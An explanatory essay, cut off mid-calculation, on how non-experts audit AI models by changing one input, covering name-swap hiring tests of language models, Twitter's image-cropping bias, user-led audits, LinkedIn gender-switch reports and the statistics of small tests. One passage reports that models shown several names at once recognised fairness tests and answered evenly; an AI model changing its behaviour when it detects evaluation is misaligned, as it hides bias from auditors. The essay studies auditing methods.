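# Auditing AI models by changing their inputs: what non-experts can find

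## How changing one input tests a model

A person can test an AI model without seeing inside it by changing one detail of a request and comparing the answers. In an invented example, a warehouse company asks a language model, a system that generates text in reply to text, whether to interview applicants for a supervisor's job. A tester sends the model a CV under the name Claire Hudson and asks for a yes or a no. The tester then sends the same CV and question in a fresh conversation under the name Amina Yusuf. If the model answers yes for Claire and no for Amina, the name looks like the cause, because nothing else in the request changed.

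This comparison is a counterfactual probe, a test that changes one feature of an input, holds the rest fixed and compares the model's outputs. It requires no programming or access to the model's code, so people without training in machine learning can run one, and many already do. A single pair of answers measures very little. Specialists disagree about how useful the results are, partly because they disagree about what a probe measures.

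### The quantity a probe estimates

A counterfactual is the version of events that did not happen. In machine learning, as Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, defines it, the word means an alternate version of an input that differs in a few meaningful features while everything else stays the same. The arithmetic comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, who gave each case two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without. Here the treatment is the name. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, write Y(1) for the model's answer to Amina's version and Y(0) for its answer to Claire's. The effect of the name is then

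E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over many answers. If the model answers yes to Amina's CV 50 times in 100 and to Claire's 60 times in 100, the estimate is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, a gap of ten percentage points against Amina.

A tester can give a model the same CV twice, changing only the name, and observe both outcomes. This is impossible with people. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so researchers never see what would have happened otherwise.

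Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a test very close to the invented one on fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They built 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real American job postings, identical within each pair except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and told each model to answer yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favored White names, and most favored Black names, by as much as 3.01 points. The direction of the gap therefore matters as much as its size, because a tester who looks only for bias toward White names will miss the pattern in the newer models.

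Averages are necessary because a language model draws its words from a set of probabilities, so the same CV can get a yes in one conversation and a no in the next. In the example above, where the true rates are 60% and 50%, the answers to the two versions differ half the time if each is asked about only once. In two out of five of those cases, Amina gets the yes and Claire the no, the reverse of the real effect.

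In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect a set of answers to both the original request and the changed one. They measure how much the answers to the original vary among themselves, then check whether answers to the two versions differ by more than that. The method requires only sending requests and reading replies. For longer replies they compare meaning, since two sentences can recommend the same treatment in different words.

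Developers can reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature, which Gao and colleagues set to zero. But when Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran identical patient cases through clinical AI agents in *Instability Floors*, one model, running on its provider's servers, still changed its decisions at temperature zero. At the ordinary setting, their main agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs. Someone typing into a chat window usually cannot change the temperature and has to repeat the request instead, with more repeats needed for smaller effects.

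### Changes that should not matter, and changes that should

Testers change inputs for several purposes, and what an edit shows depends on what the model should have done. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds a distinction from software testing into a method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the change should not affect the output, while in a directional test it should shift the output in a known way.

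Swapping the name on a CV is an invariance test, and a failure can have two explanations. One is bias, a difference in output tied to a social group that the task does not justify. The other is brittleness, a change in output caused by an edit that should not matter for anyone, such as a rewording or a typing error. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial service for rating text as positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters in airline tweets changed the result in 10.2% of cases, and switching people's names changed it in 15.1%. Some of the name changes were like Sharon to Erin, which does not suggest a different social group, so a failure there is brittleness even though the tester edited a name.

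To tell the two apart, the tester of the CV model needs a third version of the CV that keeps the name Claire Hudson but changes "managed a team of six" to "led a team of six". If changing the verb shifts the share of yes answers as much as changing the name did, the tester has learned that the model is unsteady but has no particular reason to suspect its treatment of Amina.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions flipped a model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence flipped it almost as often, 14.1% of the time, which makes the first figure less alarming. Their explanation is that any edit to a feature also rewords the text slightly. But when they made the same comparison for models that guess people's occupations from short biographies, a clear gender bias remained. The direction of the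 changes also helps identify bias, because sensitivity to wording alone should shift answers both ways rather than consistently one way.

A difference in a model's outputs between groups can also be correct. A patient's sex is relevant to some diagnoses, and a model that ignored it would be less accurate. The tester has to decide beforehand whether changing the input should change the output, because the outputs alone can't show this.

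A model can also fail to respond to a change that should matter. Suppose the warehouse job requires a forklift licence, and the tester deletes the licence from Claire's CV. If the share of yes answers stays the same, the model is giving no weight to a stated requirement, a fault that swapping names would not have revealed. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame" to the airline tweets, and in 34.6% of cases Google's service rated the tweet noticeably more positive.

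In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models with much more extreme changes. They replaced the treatment in summaries of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball or a poison such as mustard gas. The models still drew much the same conclusions from the evidence. Even with an instruction to be sceptical, each model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average. The researchers are cautious about calling this a failure, because users often want a model to stick to the documents they supply.

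A yes-or-no decision can hide an effect of this kind that a numerical score would show. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of models that screen job applicants, scores distinguished between required qualifications in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, while yes-or-no decisions did so in only 15. For qualifications that the employer preferred but didn't require, scores did so in 27 combinations and decisions in 1. Someone testing the forklift licence is therefore better off asking for a score out of ten along with the decision.

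To produce a counterfactual explanation, the tester works backwards from the outcome, Amina's rejection, to find the smallest change to her CV that would have got her an interview. That might be one more year of experience. Shukla traces the idea to Wachter and colleagues, who proposed it as a way of explaining an automated decision without examining the system's inner workings. The explanation gives Amina something to act on, but it can be correct and still miss bias. The extra year would have got her an interview, but Claire got one without it. The tester would discover this only by comparing what a CV needs under each name.

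A tester can ask the model itself for the smallest change that would alter the answer, but its suggestion may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical questions unrelated to the CheckList work of the same short title, tried this 900 times with six models and got a valid answer in 25.3% of cases. The most common failure was a plausible edit that did not change the clinical answer. The tester therefore still has to submit the edited version and check whether the answer changes.

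### What the answers reveal from outside

A well-run probe shows that a feature affects this model's answer to this question about this CV, but it does not show the internal reason. Amina Yusuf's name may suggest a religion, an ethnicity or a family history of migration, and it may also be rarer than Claire Hudson's in the model's training text. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. It also notes that a model may associate a surname with an elite university without favouring applicants who have that surname in hiring decisions.

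Researchers partly address this by using several names for each group, so that a model's response to one unusual name is not mistaken for its treatment of the whole group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used forty pairs of first name and surname in tests of hiring, lending and medical triage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used two names per group in its first set of pain cases. Neither team found a difference between groups that was consistent across models after correcting for the number of comparisons. Young and Matthews did find large differences between systems. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, so a test of one model is poor evidence about another.

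If the tester asks the model why it rejected Amina, the explanation may leave out something that affected the decision. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which changing the inputs showed that a person's identity affected the answer, although the model's own explanation gave identity no importance. A probe can detect this kind of influence because it does not rely on the model's explanation.

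The layout of the test also affects what it can show. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models the same application under four names at once, the models ranked all four as equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and when asked, they usually identified such requests as fairness tests. Such a tie therefore doesn't show whether a model has a preference, which is why the tester in the example opened a fresh conversation for Amina's CV.

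### From matched homebuyers to matched prompts

The method is older than AI, and volunteers were involved early on. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination. From the 1960s, fair housing groups used paired testing, in which two people with equivalent finances and backgrounds pose as applicants for the same home and differ only in a trait such as race.

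In *Prove It!*, Freiberg (2019) recalls how this worked in Milwaukee, where he coordinated tests for a neighbourhood association from 1976. An experienced fair housing worker from Cleveland trained volunteers, and for 14 months matched Black and white homebuyers visited the offices of four large estate agencies. Agents steered the Black and white buyers towards different neighbourhoods. The association and 39 testers filed a federal complaint and later sued. By Freiberg's account, two of the firms went out of business, a third stopped selling homes and the fourth settled.

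The US housing department (HUD) adopted the method for national studies, the first in 1977. Its 2012 study included 8,047 paired tests. Chance affects these tests, as it does tests of a language model, because an agent may treat two callers differently for reasons unrelated to race. According to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), the researchers gave most weight to a net measure, the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the same difference of averages as in the formula for the CV.

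Researchers studying job discrimination later sent written applications instead of visiting employers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements with invented résumés, and White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names. A few researchers could now do work that had taken dozens of trained testers. Vecchione and colleagues see this as a loss as well as a gain, because the people who faced discrimination no longer took part in the research.

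Today's probes share two limits with these earlier studies. First, a callback is only one step in hiring, and Vecchione and colleagues cite evidence of substantial further discrimination after it. Second, matching removes differences that exist in real life. HUD points out that in most markets, minority testers claimed higher incomes than real minority homeseekers have, so the studies may understate discrimination. Similarly, if the model marks down foreign degrees, sending Claire's CV under Amina's name will not show it.

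### Who tests, and in what setting

Four settings recur, and they differ in who controls the comparison.

- **A user's own test.** The tester picks the names, decides when to stop and interprets the result. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, describe Twitter users who noticed that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces and tried further photographs to check.
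- **A test inside a tool.** Software lets the tester edit a field and sets the two results next to each other. The tester still chooses what to change.
- **A coordinated volunteer experiment.** An organiser fixes the names, the CV and the number of repeats, and volunteers carry out the runs or judge the answers. Milwaukee's homebuyers worked this way.
- **A public event.** Many people try to make a model misbehave, usually within a set time and under set rules. Swapping a name is one tactic among many, and a participant may never send the unchanged version for comparison.

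Specialists ran all of the large name-swapping studies of language models described above, so those studies show what the method can measure when experts use it. Most evidence about untrained testers comes from broader auditing, where people report faults found by any method.

"Untrained" here means untrained only in machine learning and auditing. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, worked with six loan officers at an Italian bank who knew lending well but typically had little formal knowledge of AI or of statistical measures of fairness. These officers are non-experts in this sense, as are a linguist who can hear that a model has misread a dialect and a nurse who knows which symptom should change a triage decision. Every probe depends on someone judging whether a change should matter. For the forklift licence, the warehouse manager is probably best placed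 to judge.

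## The view that affected people test what experts overlook

An audit, the repeated testing of a system from outside, covers only what its designers think to test. Someone auditing the warehouse company's CV model for racial bias will swap names like Claire Hudson and Amina Yusuf. If the model also marks down anyone who mentions a wheelchair basketball team, the auditor will miss it unless they thought to test for disability bias. An applicant who plays in such a team might think of that straight away. The main argument for having affected people test a system is that they run into situations its designers never imagined.

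Shen and colleagues support this view with the experience of a team that built image-captioning software. The team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias. After release, it learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". A handful of photographs would have exposed the fault, but nobody on the team had thought to try them.

Hiring more testers may not help. Crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, usually carry out checks that a researcher has designed, so the researcher's blind spots remain. Crowdworkers may also have little in common with the system's users. Some faults appear only once the public uses the system. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, was posting racist and misogynistic messages within 24 hours of its release because people talked to it in ways its developers had not foreseen.

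### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen and colleagues call the alternative "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. They collected 15 cases from news and social media and studied four of them closely. Most of this evidence is about user auditing in general, and only some of the cases involve deliberately changed inputs.

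A case usually begins by accident. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson noticed that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. The person who notices something tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. In some cases the company then changes the system. Shen and colleagues call these stages initiation, awareness raising, hypothesising and testing, and remediation. They note that many cases skip a stage or stop early.

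Two of the four cases show how much users' findings depend on what they can control. Hotel guests on Booking.com who gave the lowest mark in every category expected a score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. They tried other combinations of marks and confirmed that the score never went lower. The site later reduced its minimum to 1. On Yelp, small-business owners suspected from about 2011 that the site hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They tracked their reviews after sales calls and debated other explanations, such as a filter that treated reviewers with no profile picture as less reliable. The owners attracted far more publicity than the hotel guests, but lost in court for lack of scientific evidence. Guests could change one mark and see the new score immediately, whereas the owners had no way to hold their reviews constant while changing only whether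 they advertised.

In a user-led audit, the users choose the question and the procedure, as a researcher would in an expert audit, and they can build on one another's findings. Shen and colleagues argue that this lets users draw on their own experience of discrimination and their knowledge of how people really use the system.

The 15 cases can't show how often users' suspicions are right, because a search of news and social media mostly finds those that gained attention. Not all the users were laypeople. Latanya Sweeney, who searched for her own name and found advertisements suggesting she had an arrest record, is a professor of government and technology. Shen and colleagues describe their account of the stages as a set of "untested assumptions".

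### Cropped faces on Twitter

The best-known case did involve changed inputs. In September 2020 Colin Madland tweeted a picture of a video call in which Zoom's software had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to fit its timeline, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. He flipped the picture so that the two men changed sides, and the preview still showed him. This ruled out the possibility that the software was simply keeping the same side of every picture.

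Thousands of users joined the discussion, and many ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, users swapped the two men's ties and got McConnell again. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. Texas Public Radio (2020) reported that Twitter replied to the McConnell post, saying its own testing had found no "evidence of racial or gender bias" but that it had more analysis to do.

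Swapping the ties ruled out one rival explanation but left many others, since photographs of two people differ in far more than skin colour. Getting more evidence required testing more pairs of faces. Repeating the test with the same pictures would not have helped, because the cropping software, unlike a language model, always treated a given picture the same way.

Some users realised this. Vinay Prabhu ran an initial experiment and set up an account to run a full one, but according to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020), Twitter had not yet granted the account developer access. In a user's experiment with 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background, the software favoured the Black faces, the opposite of what the famous examples suggested.

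Twitter had tested for this bias before releasing the software. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company's staff put two faces in one image, randomised their order and recorded which one the software picked out. They compared White faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and male faces with female ones, using 200 trials for each comparison.

This weakens the episode as an example of experts overlooking a hypothesis. Twitter's team had anticipated a preference for white faces and had tested for it in much the same way as the users did, although Shen and colleagues say that the team missed the bias because people used the software in ways it had not anticipated. The team missed the bias at least partly because its test was small. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the overall gap between white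 and Black faces that Twitter later measured was four points. A test of that size would miss a four-point gap about four times in five.

### What Twitter's larger study confirmed and corrected

Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They used photographs of celebrities whose race and gender were on record. In each trial, they drew one photograph at random from each of two groups, joined the two side by side and ran the cropping model. The model scores every point in an image for saliency, a prediction of how likely people are to look there, and the software crops around the highest-scoring point. The researchers ran 10,000 trials for each pairing of race and gender groups, which reduced the margin of error to one percentage point.

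A model with no preference would choose each group 50% of the time. Yee and colleagues and Twitter's summary of their work, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), give these results:

| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| Women and men | 58% |
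| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

The users were right that the software favoured white faces. But the famous examples compared a white man with a Black man, and the racial gap was smallest between men. Given random pairs of photographs of a white man and a Black man, the software would have chosen the Black man 48 times in 100. The examples were real, but they made the preference look much stronger than it was.

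Some users had reported that the software favored men over women, but it favored women. Others suspected that it focused on women's bodies, a complaint that went back to a 2019 preview that cut off two women's heads and kept two men's. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each gender and found at most three crops away from the head. These were as common for men as for women, and were usually caused by something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers add that a picture cropped to a woman's body can still demean her, because viewers don't know that a shirt number caused the crop.

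The cause of the racial gap is uncertain. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining them, the preference among men reversed in favour of Black men, and the preference among women shrank. They tentatively attribute the gap to contrast, because most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out more. This would also explain why the user with the white background got the opposite result. They stress that contrast would not excuse the unequal outcome. The users who varied backgrounds and contrast in the first days were right to do so, since they were already testing the explanation that Twitter's own researchers came to favour.

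The users also objected that they had no say in how Twitter presented their pictures. Yee and colleagues concluded that no measure of fairness could resolve this objection. Even if the model chose every group equally often, it would still select who mattered in a photograph without taking the context into account. Cropping out the darker-skinned of two people has a different meaning if the caption calls them software engineers than if it calls them criminals. Yee and colleagues recommended removing the automatic crop.

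Twitter promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, seven months before it published the study. By May 2021 its phone apps showed photographs of standard proportions in full. The users therefore won the change before anyone had measured the bias accurately.

### The bias bounty

In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021), Yee says she wanted a way for outsiders to report concerns her team had not considered. Rumman Chowdhury, a colleague at Twitter, proposed a contest modelled on the rewards companies pay hackers for finding security flaws. Twitter announced the contest in *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), released the model and its code, and gave entrants eight days to find harms "beyond what we identified ourselves".

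Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He applied beauty filters to photographs and showed that the model gave higher scores to slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. His method is closer to a true counterfactual probe than the McConnell and Obama test, because it compares a face with an altered version of itself. Halt AI, which came second, found that the software cropped out elderly and disabled people. Roya Pakzad came third for showing that it favored Latin script over Arabic, and another prize went to an entry about emoji, according to Leow (2021), in *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*. Collier (2021), in *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*, adds that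 the model tended to ignore people in headscarves.

*Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, which was not on the prize list, also built on earlier findings about race and gender, using photographs labelled by household income to test for class bias. The software favoured cheap rooms over expensive ones but expensive objects over cheap ones.

The bounty is better evidence than the 2020 tests that affected people test what experts overlook. Twitter's published studies had covered race and gender, and the entrants examined age, disability, body shape and writing systems. But entrants had to run the company's code and build their own assessment, so most people who had posted test pictures in 2020 could not have competed. Shen and colleagues make the same criticism, and suggest that such contests start by having ordinary users report what they have noticed and leave the systematic testing to specialists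 afterwards.

### How 23 people looked for bias

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, observed ordinary users directly instead of reconstructing famous cases. They recruited 23 people, prioritising members of marginalised groups, and interviewed each during a session on Google Images. The participants first ran searches that the researchers expected to show bias, such as "librarian" or "wedding", and then made up their own. Over the next 14 days, 22 of them kept a diary of possible harms online. Finally, groups of three to five met in four workshops to discuss some of the reports.

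Participants got ideas for searches from things they happened to notice, remember or discuss. One noticed that Google kept suggesting "wife" after "nagging". Another searched for maids after remembering the film *The Help*, and a third tried "gamer" because her partner had talked with her about how few women were in the gaming community.

Participants' own lives also influenced what they saw in the results. A woman who described herself as plus-size noticed the narrow range of body sizes in pictures for "group of people". In a workshop about disability, where the image results mostly showed wheelchairs and canes, a participant recalled searching online for a child's autism symptoms and finding little that fitted. Many participants also noticed gaps the researchers had not thought of, such as the absence of disabled people from the wedding pictures. This is direct evidence for the central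 claim, because the researchers had chosen the search themselves and still missed these gaps.

The diaries produced 160 reports. Participants came across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by searching for them. Only 77 reports described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 for each report, up to $30, which may have encouraged people to submit doubtful ones. They also told participants to report cases they were unsure about.

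Fourteen participants made comparisons, some of which were simple. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" to see how the pictures differed. Others searched for "nagging" and then "nagging man" and still couldn't get pictures of men nagging.

Participants had more trouble interpreting the results than finding them. Some searched for a term because they expected bias, then concluded on little or no evidence that they had found it. Some people took one or two pictures of a minority group as evidence that the group was fairly represented, while others took them as evidence that it was not. When looking at results for "beautiful woman", one participant said every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Participants also disagreed about what fair results would look like. Some thought pictures of a profession should match its actual membership,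 and others wanted more variety regardless.

The workshop groups often lacked the information to decide what had caused a result. One group discussing a report about YouTube's recommendations wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether personalised advertising was on. In another group, a member wondered whether a page of earrings shown only on white women was simply one company's advertisement. The groups could not answer such questions from a screenshot. DeVos and colleagues suggest letting testers ask the person who made the report follow-up questions.

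### From a suspicion to a finding

The evidence supports the claim that users can suggest what to test, including some faults that specialists have missed, but whether users can also prove a fault exists depends on the kind of fault. This is a narrower claim than Shen and colleagues make when they call users "powerful" at exposing harm. Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single example can establish from faults that require a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as "gorillas", that label was enough to establish the fault. The software should never have applied it to anyone, so nobody needed to check whether it made the same mistake with white people.

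Bias in a CV model or a photo crop, by contrast, is visible only as a pattern across many pairs. Sweeney had the training to look for such a pattern herself. After seeing the arrest advertisements beside her own name, she searched for many names common among Black Americans and compared the results statistically with those for other names. Most users with the same suspicion will need someone else, or a suitable tool, to find the pattern.

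Supporters of user-led testing can reply that demanding statistical proof favours companies, which have data and access that users lack. Twitter users were right about race with only a few dozen striking pictures, even though the company's first test, which was quantitative, was wrong. DeVos and colleagues add that disagreement between testers may be informative, because people from different social groups can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. These are good reasons to investigate users' reports promptly, but the reports can still be wrong, as the Twitter users' were about gender.

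The argument also assumes that affected people can see what a system does to them. DeVos and colleagues point out that public officials, not families or defendants, are the direct users of software for child welfare decisions and for predicting reoffending. Similarly, a job applicant like Amina would receive a rejection from the warehouse company but would not see the answer Claire got with the same CV.

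## The view that informal comparisons mislead

People who can see how a system treats them may still be wrong about why. A tester might change one detail, see the output change, and conclude that the detail was responsible. Critics of informal testing object that the output might have changed anyway. They argue that loose comparisons lead testers to report faults that disappear when someone repeats the test under controlled conditions, and to miss real ones. Critics can hold this view without believing that the system is fair.

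A 2025 experiment on LinkedIn shows how an informal comparison can mislead. Women changed an input, setting their profiles to male, to find out whether more people would see their posts. But the output was the size of an audience, which depends on other people as well as on software.

### Women posting as men on LinkedIn

LinkedIn had recently added language models to the system that chooses posts for each user's feed, and some heavy users were complaining that their audiences had shrunk. The entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans began by asking two men to publish the same post as they did. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025) reports that the women had more than 150,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400. Gallop's post reached 801 people, while one of the men reached 10,408.

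That autumn Megan Cornish, a mental health professional whose audience had been falling for months, asked ChatGPT to make her profile more "male coded". Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that the chatbot removed words like "communicator" and added phrases about "driving ethical growth". Cornish also changed her pronouns. Within a week her impressions, the number of times LinkedIn showed her posts, had quadrupled. Her account of this went viral, and other women tried the switch under the hashtag #WearthePants. The table gives some of the results from Telford, Davis, Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, and TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*.

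| User | What changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Pronouns and wording | Impressions quadrupled within a week |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% |
| Marilynn Joyner | Gender setting | Impressions up 238% within a day |
| Simone Bonnett | Gender, name, pronouns and photo | Impressions up 300% |
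| "Michelle" (not her real name) | Gender, name and tone | Impressions up 200% |
| Frank Dias | Gender, from male to female | Engagement fell immediately |
| Cass Cooper | Gender and apparent race | Reach fell |

Cooper, an inclusion strategist who is Black, suspected that white women were repeating Cornish's test without considering race. In Telford's account, Cooper's reach dropped sharply when she made her profile look like a white man's, and she did even worse when she then posted as a Black man. Hinchliffe and TechFinitive mention only the switch to a Black man. Cooper concluded that the platform treats "Black + male" differently from "white + male".

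This is plausible. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented CVs in which leading AI models favoured women and marked down Black men with identical qualifications. But a feed that favours white men should have rewarded Cooper's first switch, and Telford reports the opposite. Telford also looked through hundreds of posts and comments and found men and women who saw no meaningful change after switching.

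LinkedIn denied that gender had any effect. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, said its systems "do not use demographic information" to decide who sees a post and rely on signals such as a member's position, industry, network and activity. Jain added that LinkedIn's staff had tested some of the posts in question. According to the statement that Social Media Today quotes, the posts had drawn different levels of engagement, but gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution. Jain also argued that side-by-side snapshots of a person's own posts don't establish bias, partly because competition for attention was growing. The company told Davis that posting had risen 15% in a year and comments 24%.

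LinkedIn has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its objection to the snapshots is sound.

### Other explanations for the gains

Cornish changed her pronouns and her wording together, so her result can't show which change mattered. Michelle had the same problem because, during her week as "Michael", she also wrote in the simpler, more direct style she uses when ghostwriting posts for her husband.

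Readers can also react to a new name or photo. *Economists studied racial discrimination in LinkedIn job networking*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports a field experiment with more than 400 fictitious profiles. LinkedIn members were 13% less likely to accept a connection request from a Black man than from a white man. If readers respond to who seems to be posting, a post's reach can change even when the software ignores gender and race.

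Taylor's report is stronger because she said she changed only the setting. As Social Media Today points out, readers' own prejudice is a less likely explanation when the name and photo stay the same. But joining a viral trend can also attract readers. Rachel Fairley, a marketing specialist who usually got between 30 and 300 views, announced her switch on International Men's Day and had 55 reposts within two hours. She accepted that the subject was clickbait, but replied that people have to see a post before they can share it, and said her older posts were doing better too. The setting might have caused that improvement, or new visitors might have been looking through her profile.

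Gallop and Evans avoided some of these problems by having everyone publish the same text, but their comparison was weakened by differences in the four accounts' followers and histories. Gallop had been on LinkedIn for 20 years, and a large following built over that time may include many people who rarely log in. Switching the gender on one account keeps the followers the same but compares posts from different days.

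Reach varies widely from one post to the next without any change of gender. Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird* reports 28,873 impressions for one of an author's last two posts and 181,026 for the other. The more widely seen post had over six times as many impressions but drew fewer reactions, comments and reposts. Most of the gains in the table are smaller than this. Ferguson's was larger, about ninefold, but she compared a single day with the seven before it, and one day's figures vary more than a week's.

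The timing of a switch can also create an apparent gain. Suppose a woman's posts reach 1,000 people in a typical week, with random ups and downs. After a bad week, when they reach only 400, she decides to change her setting. The following week will probably be closer to typical. If her posts reach 1,000 people again, she records a gain of 150% that would have happened anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects anyone who starts a test because recent results have been unusually bad.

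Cornish and Joyner both switched after their reach had been falling for months. Regression to the mean explains recovery from a bad week much better than recovery from a bad half-year. If a change to the feed had caused the decline, there is no reason for reach to have recovered in the same week as the switch, unless the new wording or the attention around the trend helped. Their reports therefore deserve more weight than a report from someone reacting to one poor week.

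A single user could have run a much better test of the setting. She would write the numbers one to eight on slips of paper, draw four from a hat, and set her profile to male in those weeks only. She would keep her style the same throughout and not mention the experiment. The draw would prevent her from switching just after a bad week. There are 70 ways to choose four weeks out of eight, so if the setting has no effect, the chance that all four "male" weeks beat all four "female" weeks is 1 in 70. A setting that quadrupled reach would have a good chance of producing that result, but one with a small effect would not.

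### Who reports a result

The published results could mislead even if every participant had tested carefully. Suppose that reach doubles by chance in 10% of weeks and that 1,000 people change the setting. About 100 of them will see their reach double even if the setting does nothing. Those 100 have something to report, while most of the other 900 have little reason to post. A reader who sees 50 honest reports of a doubling learns almost nothing about the setting without knowing how many people tried it.

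LinkedIn's feed makes this worse because reach, the thing being measured, also determines how many people see each result. Even on a perfectly fair platform, a woman whose reach rose ninefold would report her result to far more people than a woman whose reach fell.

Larger gains are less likely to be due to chance, but some will still occur by chance in a large enough group. If a user's reach rises ninefold in one week out of a thousand, one person in the group of 1,000 should see it happen. Gallop has been tracking women who made the switch and plans to publish the results, according to TechFinitive. If she finds these women through their posts, her sample will have the same bias. She would need to list participants before they switched, get a result from every one of them, and compare them with similar users who changed nothing over the same weeks.

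### The same errors with a language model

Language models are easier to test than a feed because a tester can send the same request many times in an afternoon and no audience is involved. Chance still affects the results.

Take the invented warehouse company again. A tester submits the CV 20 times as Claire Hudson and 20 times as Amina Yusuf, and counts the replies that strongly recommend an interview. Claire gets 14 and Amina gets 8, which is 70% against 40%. To judge the gap, the tester divides it by its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap would typically vary if someone repeated the whole test:

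z = (0.70 − 0.40) / √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.40 × 0.60/20) = 0.30 / 0.15 = 2.0

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, which for this formula means a z above 1.96. The result is only just significant, and the formula is approximate for so few runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, puts the probability at 11%, which is not significant. The gap of 30 percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from less than 1 point to 59.

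Smaller gaps need many more runs. Suppose the true rates are 60% for Claire and 50% for Amina, and the tester wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result. The number of runs needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs. Detecting a two-point gap, about the size that Gao and colleagues found for race in GPT-3.5-turbo, would take nearly 10,000 runs per version if the rates were close to 50%.

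With 20 runs per version, about one tester in ten would detect the ten-point gap. The other nine might conclude that the model is fair, which is as much a mistake as a false alarm. The tester who detects the gap will overestimate it, because with so few runs a gap usually has to reach about 30 points to be statistically significant. If people publish only their significant results, readers will think the bias is about three times as large as it is.

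Trying many probes causes a further problem. Suppose someone tests 20 features that have no effect at all, such as hobbies, street names and fonts. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that at least one comes out "significant" is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

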